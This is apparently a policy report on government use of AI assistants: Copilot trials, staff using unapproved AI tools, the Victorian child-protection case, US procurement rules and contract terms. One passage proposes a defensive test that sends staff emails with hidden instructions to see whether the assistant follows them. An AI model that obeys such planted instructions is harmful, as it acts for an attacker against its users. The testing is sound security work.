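The cross-government trial found a saving of 26 minutes a day, while the Department for Business and Trade found no firm evidence of higher productivity. Both can be correct, because saving officials time does not always increase a department's output. Suppose an official uses Copilot to summarise a report and finishes half an hour early. She would report the saving in a survey, and timing her work might confirm it. But if the briefing then waits three days for a minister's approval, the department produces nothing sooner. If she spends the half hour on a walk, she may be happier, but the department produces nothing extra.

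The Government Digital Service could not determine how staff spent the time they saved. At the benefits ministry, 89% of those who saved time reported using it for other work. Interviewees at Business and Trade said they spent it on strategic work, training and lunchtime walks. These answers don't show how much more the departments achieved. Measuring that would require counting output, such as cases closed or letters answered, and checking its quality.

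Business and Trade's usage data also make it hard to apply the 26-minute average to everyone with a licence. Its licence holders used Copilot an average of 1.14 times per working day. At that rate, each use would have to save about 23 minutes to add up to 26 minutes a day. Summarising a long meeting might save that much, but help with an email would not.

### When a licence pays for itself

If a licence costs £20 a month, or £240 a year, and an hour of an official's time costs the government £25, including pension and other employment costs, the licence must save 9.6 useful hours a year to pay for itself. That is about 2.6 minutes per working day for an official who works 220 days a year.

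The assumed price is plausible. Information Age reported that Australia's trial cost more than A$1.2 million, or about A$160 to A$210 per licence for six months, depending on which participant count is correct. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) calculated that a mid-level official would need to redirect about 13 minutes a week to more valuable work, which is also 2.6 minutes a day.

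| Assumption | Value of time saved per licence per year | Value divided by licence cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every licence holder saves 26 minutes a day | £2,380 | 9.9 |
| Only half of that saving is real | £1,190 | 5.0 |
| The full saving is real, but half of the licences lie idle | £1,190 | 5.0 |
| Half of the saving is real and half of the licences lie idle | £600 | 2.5 |
| Only a tenth of the saving turns into useful work | £240 | 1.0 |

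Licences therefore look like good value even if half of them go unused, as at the US House in August 2026. In that case, each active user would need to save 5.2 minutes a day to cover the cost of all the licences. The calculation fails if hardly any of the saved time becomes useful work, and the trials did not measure how much of it did.

Saving staff time doesn't reduce a department's spending unless it hires fewer people or buys less overtime, because salaries stay the same. In the table's case where both halves apply, 1,000 licences would save staff time worth about £356,000 a year more than the licences cost. That surplus would have to cover training, technical support, correcting file permissions and any harm from leaks.

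Some spending on training is probably worthwhile. In Australia, 75% of participants who had received at least three forms of training felt confident using Copilot, 28 percentage points more than among those who had received one. People who were already keen may have sought out more training, so training may not have caused the difference.

Some employees may also benefit more than the average. Neurodivergent staff at Business and Trade were more likely to recommend Copilot than their colleagues. One employee with a hearing disability could relax in meetings because a transcript would include anything they missed. The department compared many groups, so some differences could have arisen by chance, but the Australian Treasury also found unexpected benefits for neurodivergent staff. A blanket ban may hurt these employees more than the average saving suggests.

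### What the trials found about security and records

The clearest security finding came from Australia, where Copilot let some participants open documents they should not have been able to see, mostly because their agencies had stored or labelled the files carelessly. Copilot also did not work with Janusseal, a labelling program that some agencies use for sensitive information. Microsoft attributed the incompatibility to Janusseal's labels and pointed to a built-in safeguard. The British cross-government report similarly warned that Copilot might expose faults in file permissions.

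Australian agencies set different limits during the same trial. Some prohibited sensitive information in Copilot, while others trusted Microsoft's arrangements and allowed it. Participants did not know whether meeting transcripts were open to freedom-of-information requests, and two worried that colleagues would speak less freely if they were. Some agencies did not allow transcription after staff complained of pressure to agree to recording. The Digital Transformation Agency told a Senate committee that the value of one-off security assessments needed more study, according to IDM's *DTA Reveals Early Insights from Government Copilot Trial*.

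Staff at Britain's Department for Business and Trade often did not understand the rules for using Microsoft 365 Copilot. Some had not read the security guidance, and others confused the tool with Copilot Chat, a separate product they could also use. A colleague without a licence asked, "what you put in, where does it go?" Many staff who were unsure avoided using Copilot even where the rules probably allowed it.

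These problems did not usually lead institutions to refuse the tools. Pennsylvania widened access to AI tools from June 2025, and Britain's benefits ministry gave all its staff a free version of Copilot in April 2025. The Australian Treasury's evaluators recommended that any further rollout begin with a small group. Business and Trade removed the licences when its pilot ended, but they had been planned to last only three months, and its report does not describe the removal as a security decision. Published evaluations may still give too favourable a picture, because an institution that quietly drops a product has little reason to write a report about it.

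### Did the trials test the reasons for restriction?

The trials mainly tested the benefits of use, measuring time and satisfaction in detail. The British cross-government and Australian reports described the risk of files being exposed but did not count how often it happened. Britain's benefits ministry gave licences only to head-office staff, so its trial did not cover the employees who deal with claimants in Jobcentres. Copilot's agents became available partway through the cross-government trial, and the evaluators left them out of their analysis.

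A pilot cannot test some of the reasons for restricting AI assistants. Even if an assistant summarizes meetings well for three months, the institution won't learn from that whether an American court could order Microsoft to hand over the transcripts, or whether a government should trust the supplier. Institutions have to answer those questions by examining the law, the contract and the company.

Restrictions can also reduce the benefits that a pilot measures. Staff at the Australian Treasury found Copilot worse than AI products they had used elsewhere, partly because of the department's own security settings. Most used it no more than two or three times a week. iTnews' *Treasury M365 Copilot review estimates 13-minute efficiency gain* reported that 92% had expected it to reduce time on low-value work, while 62% reported savings on basic administrative work by the end. An institution that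 tests only a restricted version may therefore underestimate how useful AI could be to its staff.

Institutions could test several of the security and records risks directly and at little cost. Before a pilot, administrators could place dummy personnel files in badly protected folders and count how many Copilot brings up. They could send participants harmless emails with hidden instructions and see whether the assistant follows them. A records officer could make a mock freedom-of-information request and check whether staff can find the relevant chats. Reviewers could also check a sample of prompts, with participants' knowledge, for prohibited information. Each test would give the institution a number to compare with the minutes saved.

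## Whether staff follow the rules

People in a pilot have a licence and know that someone will evaluate how they use it, but most rules also have to work for staff without either. Unsanctioned use, which researchers and security companies often call "shadow AI", means using an assistant for official work without the institution's approval or against its rules. It is hard to count because people hide it and because opening a chatbot at work may not break any rule.

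### What public workers report

*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public workers in ten countries, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About 68% had used generative AI at work. In every region, the share who had used it was far higher than the share whose organisation had adopted AI.

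| Region | Respondents | Had used generative AI at work | Said their organisation had adopted AI | Knew of a domestic guideline or law on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 999 | 55% | 36% | 8% (the government's 2024 framework) |
| United States | 950 | 70% | 32% | 8% (a bill on AI accountability) |
| Seven EU countries | 568 | 65% | 19% | 25% (the EU's AI Act) |
| South Africa | 845 | 84% | Just over 50% | Nearly 50% (the national AI policy framework) |

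In Britain, use had risen from 22% in the team's 2023 survey. The increase is large enough that it probably reflects a real change, but the reported levels of use may be too high. Prolific attracts people comfortable with technology, 64% of the respondents were under 40, and the questionnaire was in English even in Germany and Poland. France contributed only 59 people. The researchers did not weight the answers to match each country's workforce.

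The gap between use and adoption does not show how many people broke a rule. A teacher in Spain who asks ChatGPT for ten quiz questions has used AI before her school adopted it, but the school may allow this or have no rule about it. Some respondents may also not know what their organisation has bought. Esnaashari and colleagues infer that workers without an approved tool are probably using consumer versions. That is plausible, but it does not show whether their employers object.

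The figures on awareness are weak evidence about internal rules. The British framework was written for central government, where only 21% of the British respondents worked, and the *AI Playbook* had replaced it a month before the survey. Slightly more Americans (9%) than Britons claimed to know the framework, so some people were probably guessing. More than half of all respondents said there was not enough guidance, which is better evidence that rules are not reaching staff.

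Other surveys have asked about rule-breaking directly. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 48,000 people in all sectors, 44% of whom admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies. In a 2026 Thomson Reuters report, about 27% of government professionals admitted using tools their organisation had not approved, compared with 34% of professionals in general. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers in another survey admitted secretly using banned tools.

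The share of people who admit to using banned tools is almost twice the share who admit to using unsanctioned ones. It should be lower, because every banned tool is also unsanctioned. The surveys evidently reached different people or asked the question differently. The 27% figure is the most relevant to government, but it counts only people willing to admit their use.

KPMG (2025) found that half of the Canadian public servants who use AI at work rely on publicly available tools. Canada's federal guide allows such tools for harmless information, so this figure includes some permitted use.

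### Case notes in British councils

In interviews that Lyu and colleagues held in mid-2025, several of the 17 participants said that council employees were using ChatGPT "secretly" or "unsafely" and pasting sensitive internal case notes into public tools. One participant said that a council's traffic to ChatGPT had increased by well over a thousand users a month.

Entering case notes about a child's special needs into a public AI tool would clearly breach any of the national rules on such tools. But the participants were mostly describing what other people did, and the researchers did not check the prompts. The interviews are good evidence that people close to the work see a problem, but they don't establish how common it is.

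### Traces of AI in published documents

Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, looked for AI use in documents rather than asking staff. They ran 3,068 documents from four American and six Chinese sources linked to government through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. By early 2026, it flagged an average of 5% of the text in the American sources (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%) and 7% in the Chinese ones (2% to 12%).

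The average for *Military Review*, a US Army journal, was 10%. It was zero for the White House science office, but that result is based on only five documents from 2026.

The confidence intervals account for chance in which documents were sampled, but not for Pangram's errors. Atkinson and O'Bryan checked for false alarms using documents from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Pangram flagged about 1% of that year's text from China's internet regulator and almost nothing in the other nine sources. Atkinson and O'Bryan did not check how much AI text Pangram missed, so they give no complete error rate. Pangram may not detect a chatbot's draft that someone has rewritten. Its maker helped fund the study.

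Even a perfect detector of AI-written text could not identify unsanctioned use from the text alone. An officer who wrote an essay for *Military Review* in 2026, for example, could have used the Pentagon's own AI platform with permission.

### Penalties that nobody has seen in Congress

In August 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer carried a Washington Post report based on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staff. Most of the staff said they did not know the rules on AI. In theory, an aide who breaks them can lose access to AI tools, be suspended or fired, or face a fine or prison, but nobody the Post asked knew of either chamber formally disciplining anyone. The House's chief administrative officer would not comment on possible enforcement, and the Senate's Sergeant at Arms did not respond.

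The lack of known cases could mean that violations are rare, that offices deal with them quietly, or that nobody is looking. Some evidence supports the last two. A Republican press secretary discovered that her assistant had used AI against their office's policy, and dealt with it through what she called "a very robust conversation". The chambers mostly depend on aides to report themselves or their colleagues, which aides can hardly do if they don't know the rules.

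Visible mistakes are also a poor guide to whether staff have broken the rules. The amendment summary from Representative Luna's office, which still contained the words "Claude responded", was within the rules. An aide who pasted a constituent's diagnosis into a personal account would break them, and the public would see no sign of it.

### A child protection report in Victoria

In one of the best-documented enforcement cases, a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT in 2023 to help write a court report about a young child whose parents faced charges of sexual offences. The report described how the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes, then listed the same doll among the "age-appropriate toys" it gave as evidence of good parenting. A lawyer for the worker's department noticed the strange language, and the department withdrew the report. The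 errors did not change any decision about the child.

*Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the state's information commissioner, OVIC, describes how hard it was to establish what had happened. OVIC could not see the prompts because they were in the worker's own ChatGPT account. The worker denied entering personal information, but OVIC concluded that the worker probably had, partly because names appeared throughout the passages that seemed to come from ChatGPT, and partly because colleagues described a demonstration that used clients' names.

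The department then tried to find out who else was using ChatGPT. Its logs showed that nearly 900 of its roughly 7,000 employees had opened the website in the second half of 2023, but did not show what they had typed. When the chief information officer asked them for examples of safe and constructive use, ten replied. Senior staff also reviewed 796 cases from the worker's unit and found signs of ChatGPT use in 100 of them. The reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a passage came from a chatbot or was bad work.

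### Five ways to seek compliance

OVIC decided that guidance alone could not manage the risks in child protection. It ordered the department to block 15 named tools for child protection staff by 5 November 2024 and keep them blocked for two years. The department also had to switch off Microsoft 365 Copilot for the same staff and scan regularly for new tools to block. Blocking makes casual use on office computers much harder, but staff can still use the tools on their own phones. The department had to report to OVIC four times on how well the measures worked, most recently in September 2026. The results do not appear to be public.

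*Monitoring.* Victoria's website logs showed who had visited ChatGPT, but not whether they had translated a phrase or uploaded a case file. Software that inspects outgoing text can detect more. CISA's system flagged its director's uploads, but too late to stop them. An approved assistant that logs prompts provides the fullest record, but that record excludes personal accounts, which the institution most needs to know about.

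Before the court report, Victoria's department had briefed only managers and leaders on the risks of generative AI. It later held two lunchtime sessions, each with 500 or more staff, but these dealt mainly with phishing and hackers. OVIC had reason to call the training inadequate, but the case does not show what good training would achieve. In Australia's Copilot trial, evaluators found that better-trained staff felt more confident, but greater confidence does not mean that they entered less forbidden data.

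Senator Elissa Slotkin's office makes unannounced checks on its staff's use of AI but has published no results. The Victorian review suggests that checking finished documents is slow and often inconclusive. Checking the prompts in an office account would be more reliable, but it would also show an employer more about how its staff think and work than many staff would like.

Providing a good approved assistant removes one reason for staff to use personal accounts. *GenAI in EU public administrations* (2026), a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, drew on 31 interviews in eight administrations. Some employees relied on personal accounts when they had no official tool, and some preferred commercial products even when they had one, because the commercial products could do more. One data scientist suspected that this "grey area use" was very significant. The report also found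 that users were generally aware of the risks and often set their own limits, such as keeping to low-risk tasks.

The 48,000-person study in *Detecting Shadow AI* also suggests that providing an approved tool only partly solves the problem. About 70% of the employees who used AI at work used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer, so some used both.

### Do bans backfire?

Many critics argue that bans increase leakage by pushing staff to personal accounts. Some staff may well switch to their phones after a block, but leakage rises only if they send out more sensitive information there than all staff sent before the block.

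Suppose 130 people in an office of 1,000 use consumer ChatGPT on their work computers, and each uploads a sensitive document twice a year, for 260 uploads in total. The office then blocks the website, and 40 of the 130 continue on their phones while the rest stop. If the 40 keep the same habits, uploads fall to 80 a year. For the block to increase uploads, each of the 40 would have to upload more than six documents a year, even though moving a file to a phone takes extra effort.

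Now suppose the office also provides an approved assistant, and only 20 people keep using their own accounts. Uploads to consumer services then fall to 40, half as many as under the block alone. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a ban can be worse than a good approved tool and still better than unrestricted use of consumer versions.

Most of the figures in this debate come from an index of AI in the public sector that the polling firm Public First published in February 2026. ITIF (2026) describes it as a survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, sponsored by Google, which sells AI assistants to governments. According to Euronews (2026), 70% of active AI users in organisations with limited guidance used AI without their employer's knowledge. *U.K. Government AI Adoption*, a blog post by the security vendor Kiteworks, adds that 64% of public servants in "low-enablement"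 workplaces used personal logins for AI at work.

Neither figure measures the effect of a ban, because an organisation with limited guidance may have banned nothing. The figure for personal logins may also be partly circular. Public First's description of how it scores access to AI includes the use of workplace tools "rather than personal or shadow systems". If answers about this helped decide which workplaces counted as low-enablement, personal logins would be more common there by definition.

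IBM's 2025 study of data breaches found that breaches cost $670,000 more on average in organisations with high levels of unsanctioned AI use. That is a reason to take unsanctioned use seriously, but the comparison does not show whether a ban would help, because organisations with weak security may have both more unsanctioned use and costlier breaches.

To test the claim, researchers would need to compare similar offices before and after a block, preferably assigning offices at random. Some offices would get only the block, and others would get the block and an approved assistant. Researchers would also need a third group with unrestricted access to consumer tools to show whether the block alone increased leakage, but an institution might reasonably refuse to allow this.

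Counting what staff enter on their own phones is harder. Researchers could ask staff whether they have entered sensitive information, and have each person privately toss a coin before responding. Those who get heads answer "yes", and those who get tails answer truthfully, so a "yes" doesn't reveal whether that person entered anything sensitive. If 60% answer "yes", about 50 percentage points come from the coin. The other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of staff have entered sensitive information. The method needs a large sample because the coin adds a lot of noise, and it still relies on people following the instructions.

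No published study appears to have made this comparison. The Joint Research Centre's interviews support the claim that some staff use personal accounts when official tools are missing or poor, but they do not measure leakage. Victoria's department could count visits to ChatGPT before and after its block, but it had no comparison group, and its logs cover only its own devices.

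## Contract terms and their effect on wider AI policy

An institution can block a website or log what its staff type, but only its contract limits what a supplier does with a prompt after receiving it. Each department used to negotiate these limits itself, but in the United States, central offices now write many of them for the whole executive branch.

### Three memoranda from the president's budget office

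The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two of its three current memoranda on 3 April 2025. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. According to National Law Review, agencies must publish a list of their AI uses at least once a year, offer an appeal to people affected by AI-enabled decisions, and stop any high-impact use that lacks the minimum safeguards.

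The second, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), covers buying. It requires contracts to permanently prohibit suppliers from training commercial models on an agency's non-public prompts, or on the answers, unless the agency explicitly consents. A supplier may keep agency data only when the contract's purpose reasonably requires it. Agencies must also look for ways to avoid dependence on one supplier, prefer American AI, and consider whether contractors should disclose any use of AI that the agency did not request. These rules apply to purchases agencies opened to bids on or after 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when agencies extend them.

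M-25-22 exempts common commercial products that merely contain some AI. A word processor that corrects grammar is exempt, but one that an agency buys mainly for its AI is probably not. It is therefore debatable whether the exemption covers assistants included in software an agency already has.

The third memorandum, M-26-04, followed in December 2025. It carries out President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI", which set two principles for language models that the government buys. They must be truthful, and they must be politically neutral unless the user asks for a partisan answer. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies to request at least four things from a supplier:

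- its acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may not do with the model
- a summary of the model's training, risks and test results
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

An agency that wants more information can ask a supplier for the standing instructions it gives its model, the kinds of output its safety filters block, and any changes it made to satisfy a foreign government's rules. Agencies should generally not demand the model's parameters. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The memorandum does not bind national security systems, and it expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

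### The General Services Administration's clause

Memoranda bind agencies, so the government must write their requirements into contracts to bind suppliers. The General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a standard AI contract clause on 6 March 2026. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) warned that the clause would override suppliers' own commercial terms. The clause would also have licensed the government to use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

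That licence resembled the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" of Claude, and GSA proposed it a week after the President told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. But the draft text in GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is dated February 2026, so officials had probably begun writing it before the ban.

GSA dropped the broad licence in a second draft that June. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) pointed out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the draft still applied to model developers who might have no part in the government contract. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called this unworkable for open-weight models. A company that downloads such a model may have no contract with its developer, so there is nobody to sign the terms.

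GSA published the final text at the end of September, and it took effect on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause now covers AI the government buys, but not AI that contractors use internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. The clause expressly includes AI-enabled document and productivity tools, which settles much of the uncertainty that M-25-22 left about built-in assistants.

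Suppliers must report a material violation within 72 hours, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. They have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens a model's safety guardrails or makes its answers worse. The government can suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had fixed the problem.

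The clause also protects "government usage context", which it defines as records that are created by the government's use of the model and reveal how the government works. If a hundred analysts suddenly start asking about one port, the pattern could expose a planned operation even if no single prompt is sensitive. A ban on training with prompts might not stop a supplier from studying that pattern.

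The clause is currently a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's normal regulations that the agency can use until it withdraws the policy or completes formal rulemaking. GSA planned to add the clause to its main schedule of standing contracts on 6 November. It has not announced dates for the formal rule.

### The same aims in Europe and Australia

The European Union's model clauses for buying AI are voluntary. Procurement specialists working with the European Commission updated them in March 2025, in a full version for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk and a light version for others. An assistant that drafts emails would normally need only the light version. A public body attaches the clauses to its main contract, which covers matters such as price and liability.

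| Aim | OMB memoranda | GSA clause | EU model clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on government data | No training of commercial models on non-public prompts or answers without consent | Outside service providers get access only as far as the contract requires | Supplier uses the buyer's data only for the contract, unless they agree otherwise |
| Portability | Agencies consider whether they can move data and switch suppliers | Caps what a supplier at fault owes for decommissioning, at 25% of the order | Supplier hands over data sets on request |
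| Disclosure | Acceptable use policy, model summary and user guidance | Notice of violations and of harmful changes | Technical documents, logs, audits and help with explaining results |
| Political neutrality | Two principles on truth and neutrality | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity; government may test for ideological content | None |
| Permitted uses | Supplier states its limits | Overrides supplier terms that conflict with the clause | Buyer describes the intended purpose |

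The European clauses are mainly about whether a public body can explain and check a system that affects people, a concern that comes from the AI Act. The American clauses deal more with what the government's use reveals and with the model's politics. Their terms on training data are largely the same, which suggests that these terms no longer depend much on who is in power.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has also published model clauses, which are more useful for overseeing contractors' use of AI. They distinguish between buying an AI product and hiring a contractor who uses AI to do the work, and they let an agency require such a contractor to disclose that use and get permission for it. Terms like these would have addressed Deloitte's undisclosed use of AI in its review for the employment department. Under M-25-22, American agencies need only consider asking for such disclosure,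 and GSA's clause generally doesn't cover a contractor's internal tools.

### How to test a model for neutrality

Neutrality is the hardest of these terms to enforce. One method M-26-04 mentions is giving a model paired prompts on a political topic. A tester might ask for the best case for a higher minimum wage and then the best case against it, and compare the length and quality of the answers and the number of refusals. This can detect a model that argues carefully for one side but gives only a disclaimer for the other.

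Treating both sides equally works less well when the dispute is about facts. If one side's claim is false, a model that gives both sides equal treatment violates the truthfulness principle, but a model that corrects the claim may look partisan. Under these contracts, a government employee decides whether a dispute is about facts.

GSA removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" from its final clause. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, took this as a sign of how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and in a contract (Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*). But suppliers must still provide documents about the principles on request, and the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, did not know what that phrase meant, though she did not object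 to testing for bias. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final wording left officials some room to put political pressure on suppliers, but less than the drafts did.

Hickok (2026) criticised M-26-04 for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies need to amend only "to the extent practicable".

### Assistants for a dollar

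In August 2025, GSA began offering leading AI assistants to agencies for almost nothing under OneGov, its programme for negotiating directly with software companies on behalf of the whole government. The introductory prices have mostly ended.

| Product | Introductory offer | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency, until 30 September 2026 | 50% off usage charges until 31 December 2028 |
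| Claude | $1 per user, until 31 October 2026 | 40% off usage charges |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency, extended twice, now until 28 February 2027 | Not announced |

*OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) gives the ChatGPT terms. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) gives the end date of the first Claude offer, and *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) gives the latest Gemini date. OpenAI also waived a monthly fee of $15 per user.

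GSA credits the AI agreements with about $1.4 billion in savings, or $400 for each of the roughly 3.5 million employees with access. GSA's announcement does not explain the calculation, but a figure this large probably comes from comparing the discounted prices with normal ones. Few agencies would have bought a full-price licence for every employee, so government spending probably did not fall by nearly that much.

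Nicolas Chaillan, whose company Ask Sage resells access to AI models, filed formal protests within days of the offers, according to Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025). He argued that the deals broke security, pricing and competition rules, and that agencies had no clear idea what they would pay in the second year. Chaillan had a business interest in the outcome, but his point about the second year was fair.

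FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) describes a paper in which Tillipman developed the same worry. Under federal purchasing rules, agencies should be wary of suppliers that sell below cost to win a contract and recover the money later. She argued that much of the dependence on an AI assistant is behavioural. Employees build up saved projects, tested prompts and habits, which are tedious to move even if the contract guarantees that the data is portable. She wrote that the leverage agencies have now will not last past renewal.

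The renewal terms were better than that warning might suggest. GSA obtained large discounts with no minimum purchase, and the ChatGPT discount lasts 27 months. Competition among suppliers of similar products also limits what each can charge. But the 50% discount caps the price only if the list price is capped, and GSA's announcement does not mention such a cap.

Wilkinson (2026) noted in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that charging by use also makes a budget harder to plan. Suppliers bill for each token that a model reads or writes. Suppose that, after the discount, 9,500 of an agency's 10,000 employees each use $2 worth of tokens a month, and the other 500 run agents on long documents and use $200 each. The monthly bill is $119,000, and those 500 employees account for 84% of it. If another 500 employees start working the same way, the bill rises to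 $218,000, though the agency has hired nobody and bought nothing new.

An agency could respond by limiting each user's spending, which would again restrict use, but for financial reasons. It could also keep a small group working with a second assistant so that it can credibly threaten to switch in the next negotiation.

### Products redesigned for official buyers

Internal rules may also change AI outside government. A claim that a rule caused a change needs some evidence, beyond the order of events, that the change would not have happened, or not in the same form, without the rule.

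Suppliers have built products to meet government requirements. When the House blocked Copilot in March 2024, Microsoft responded that government users needed more security and that it had already announced plans for versions that met federal standards. Federal requirements were therefore helping to shape the product before the House blocked it.

The best documented change came from the European data protection supervisor's case over the Commission's use of Microsoft 365. The supervisor closed the case only after the contract and the service had changed, so its order clearly caused the improvement. But the new terms protect an institution, whereas Microsoft's EU Data Boundary also benefits private business customers. The boundary can't be credited to the case, because Microsoft announced it in May 2021, a few weeks before the investigation began.

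Evidence of an effect on consumer versions is weaker still. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in their models in autumn 2025, a few months after Trump's order. They may have wanted to reassure the government, a large customer, but both had worked on the problem earlier and had other reasons to avoid looking partisan to users. So far, only the timing links the tests to the order.

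### Terms that contractors pass on

For contractors, the legal cause is easy to establish because the clause creates the duty. Under GSA's final text, a supplier must pass the terms to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or run a model that processes government data. It must also collect written assurances from them and document its checks.

Industry managed to narrow that duty. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued over the summer that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause largely adopted this approach. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had also objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

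As a partial concession, GSA does not require contractors to pass on its requirements about foreign control for a "fully open" model, one whose developer publishes the code and training data as well as the parameters. Most well-known downloadable models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS and the main DeepSeek models, do not qualify because they come without their training data. The clause gives developers that want federal work some reason to publish more, but it is too recent to show whether any will.

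A passed-on term affects policy outside government only if companies also follow it in their private work. This can happen under an older law, which since August 2020 has generally barred federal agencies from contracting with a company that relies on certain Huawei or ZTE equipment, even in work unrelated to the government. GSA's clause doesn't cover unrelated private work, so a software company can use one model for an agency and another for its private customers. The company may still prefer to pay for a single system rather than run two, but nobody appears to have measured how often companies make that choice.

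OneGov spreads terms more directly. The new ChatGPT agreement includes GSA's AI terms and is open to Congress, the courts, and state, local and tribal governments. A congressional office or a small town that buys through it can get conditions it could hardly have negotiated alone. The agreement therefore extends executive-branch terms, with their consent, to bodies that federal security directives do not bind.

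### From official devices to the public

TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, is the usual example of a ban that began with official devices and then spread. Congress barred the app from federal devices in December 2022. In April 2024, Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025.

Some politicians treated a ban on government devices as a reason for a wider ban. Senator Josh Hawley, who had sponsored the ban on TikTok on federal devices, cited it in January 2023 when he announced a bill to ban the app nationwide. In Montana, Governor Greg Gianforte removed TikTok from state devices in December 2022 and signed a statewide ban five months later. A federal judge blocked the statewide ban before it took effect.

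Suspicion of Chinese law explains TikTok bans, both on official devices and for the public, at least as well as the theory that device bans lead to public ones. Trump tried to ban TikTok nationwide in August 2020, more than two years before the federal device ban. India banned it for everyone in June 2020 without first banning it from official devices. The European Commission, Britain and Canada all removed it from official devices in early 2023 but still let the public use it.

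Restrictions on DeepSeek fit the theory even less. Italy's privacy regulator acted to protect the public in January 2025, before most governments had addressed its use on their own devices, and the American order of 2026 does not apply to private users. Governments also have good reasons to restrict only official devices. An employer may decide what runs on its computers, but a public ban restricts what people can read and say, and in the United States it has to survive a First Amendment challenge.

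### Public money for domestic models

France best supports the idea that internal rules lead governments to fund domestic models. In June 2026 the government banned state employees from using ChatGPT, in favour of its Mistral-based assistant, and announced new AI funding on the same day. The government also pays a domestic supplier directly through a public contract, so in this limited sense the rule about foreign law did lead it to spend money on a French company.

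Whether the rule caused the wider funding is much less clear. France has had a national AI strategy since 2018, before ChatGPT existed. In November 2023 the Dutch announced GPT-NL, a language model with €13.5 million in public money, a month before their government set out its first restrictive position on civil servants' use of commercial tools. In both countries, a desire to depend less on American companies seems to have led to both the spending and the internal rules.

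The United States has the same preference in a different form. M-25-22 tells agencies to maximize their use of American AI, and GSA's March draft included a definition of "American AI Systems". The preference probably changes few purchases, since American companies already lead the market, but it would matter more to a European supplier trying to sell to an American agency.

### What lawmakers learn from their own tools

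A lawmaker who uses an assistant every day may better understand what it can do, and may regulate it differently. In the clearest early example, however, the lawmaker used the assistant to illustrate a view he already held. Representative Ted Lieu, who has a computer science degree and already wanted Congress to act, had ChatGPT write a resolution in January 2023 calling on Congress to pay attention to AI. Alexander Kolodin's deepfake bill in Arizona is similar, since Kolodin had chosen the subject himself.

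Access to an assistant may also change how legislators vote or what they propose, but this is the least tested of the possible influences, and no published study appears to measure it. Comparing the House and the Senate, which allow different tools, would not isolate the effect, because the chambers also differ in their members, rules and length of term. A better test would be to allocate scarce licences among House offices by lottery, survey members before and after, and compare their questions in hearings on AI. The House could have done this at little cost when it distributed its Copilot licences in 2025.

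Using AI, or not using it, could also sway senators' views in either direction. Senators who have never seen an AI agent work may underestimate what it can do, or may have fears that a week of using one would dispel. A chatbot supplied by a company with an interest in the vote could leave its users with a more favourable view of the technology than they would form from seeing its failures elsewhere.

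### Purchasing as regulation

Even without these indirect effects, a government that buys for millions of employees can influence an industry through its contracts. Supporters of this approach point to its speed. GSA took a little over seven months to go from its first draft to a clause in force, and it made major changes in that time. Contracting also needs no inspectors to find offenders among the public, since the supplier has agreed to the terms and wants to be paid.

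An agency can penalize a supplier by suspending its model, withholding a renewal or ending the contract. M-26-04 also directs agencies to label its requirements as "material" to payment. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false statement material to a government payment can owe three times the damage. A supplier that invents test results for its model could therefore owe these damages as well as lose the contract.

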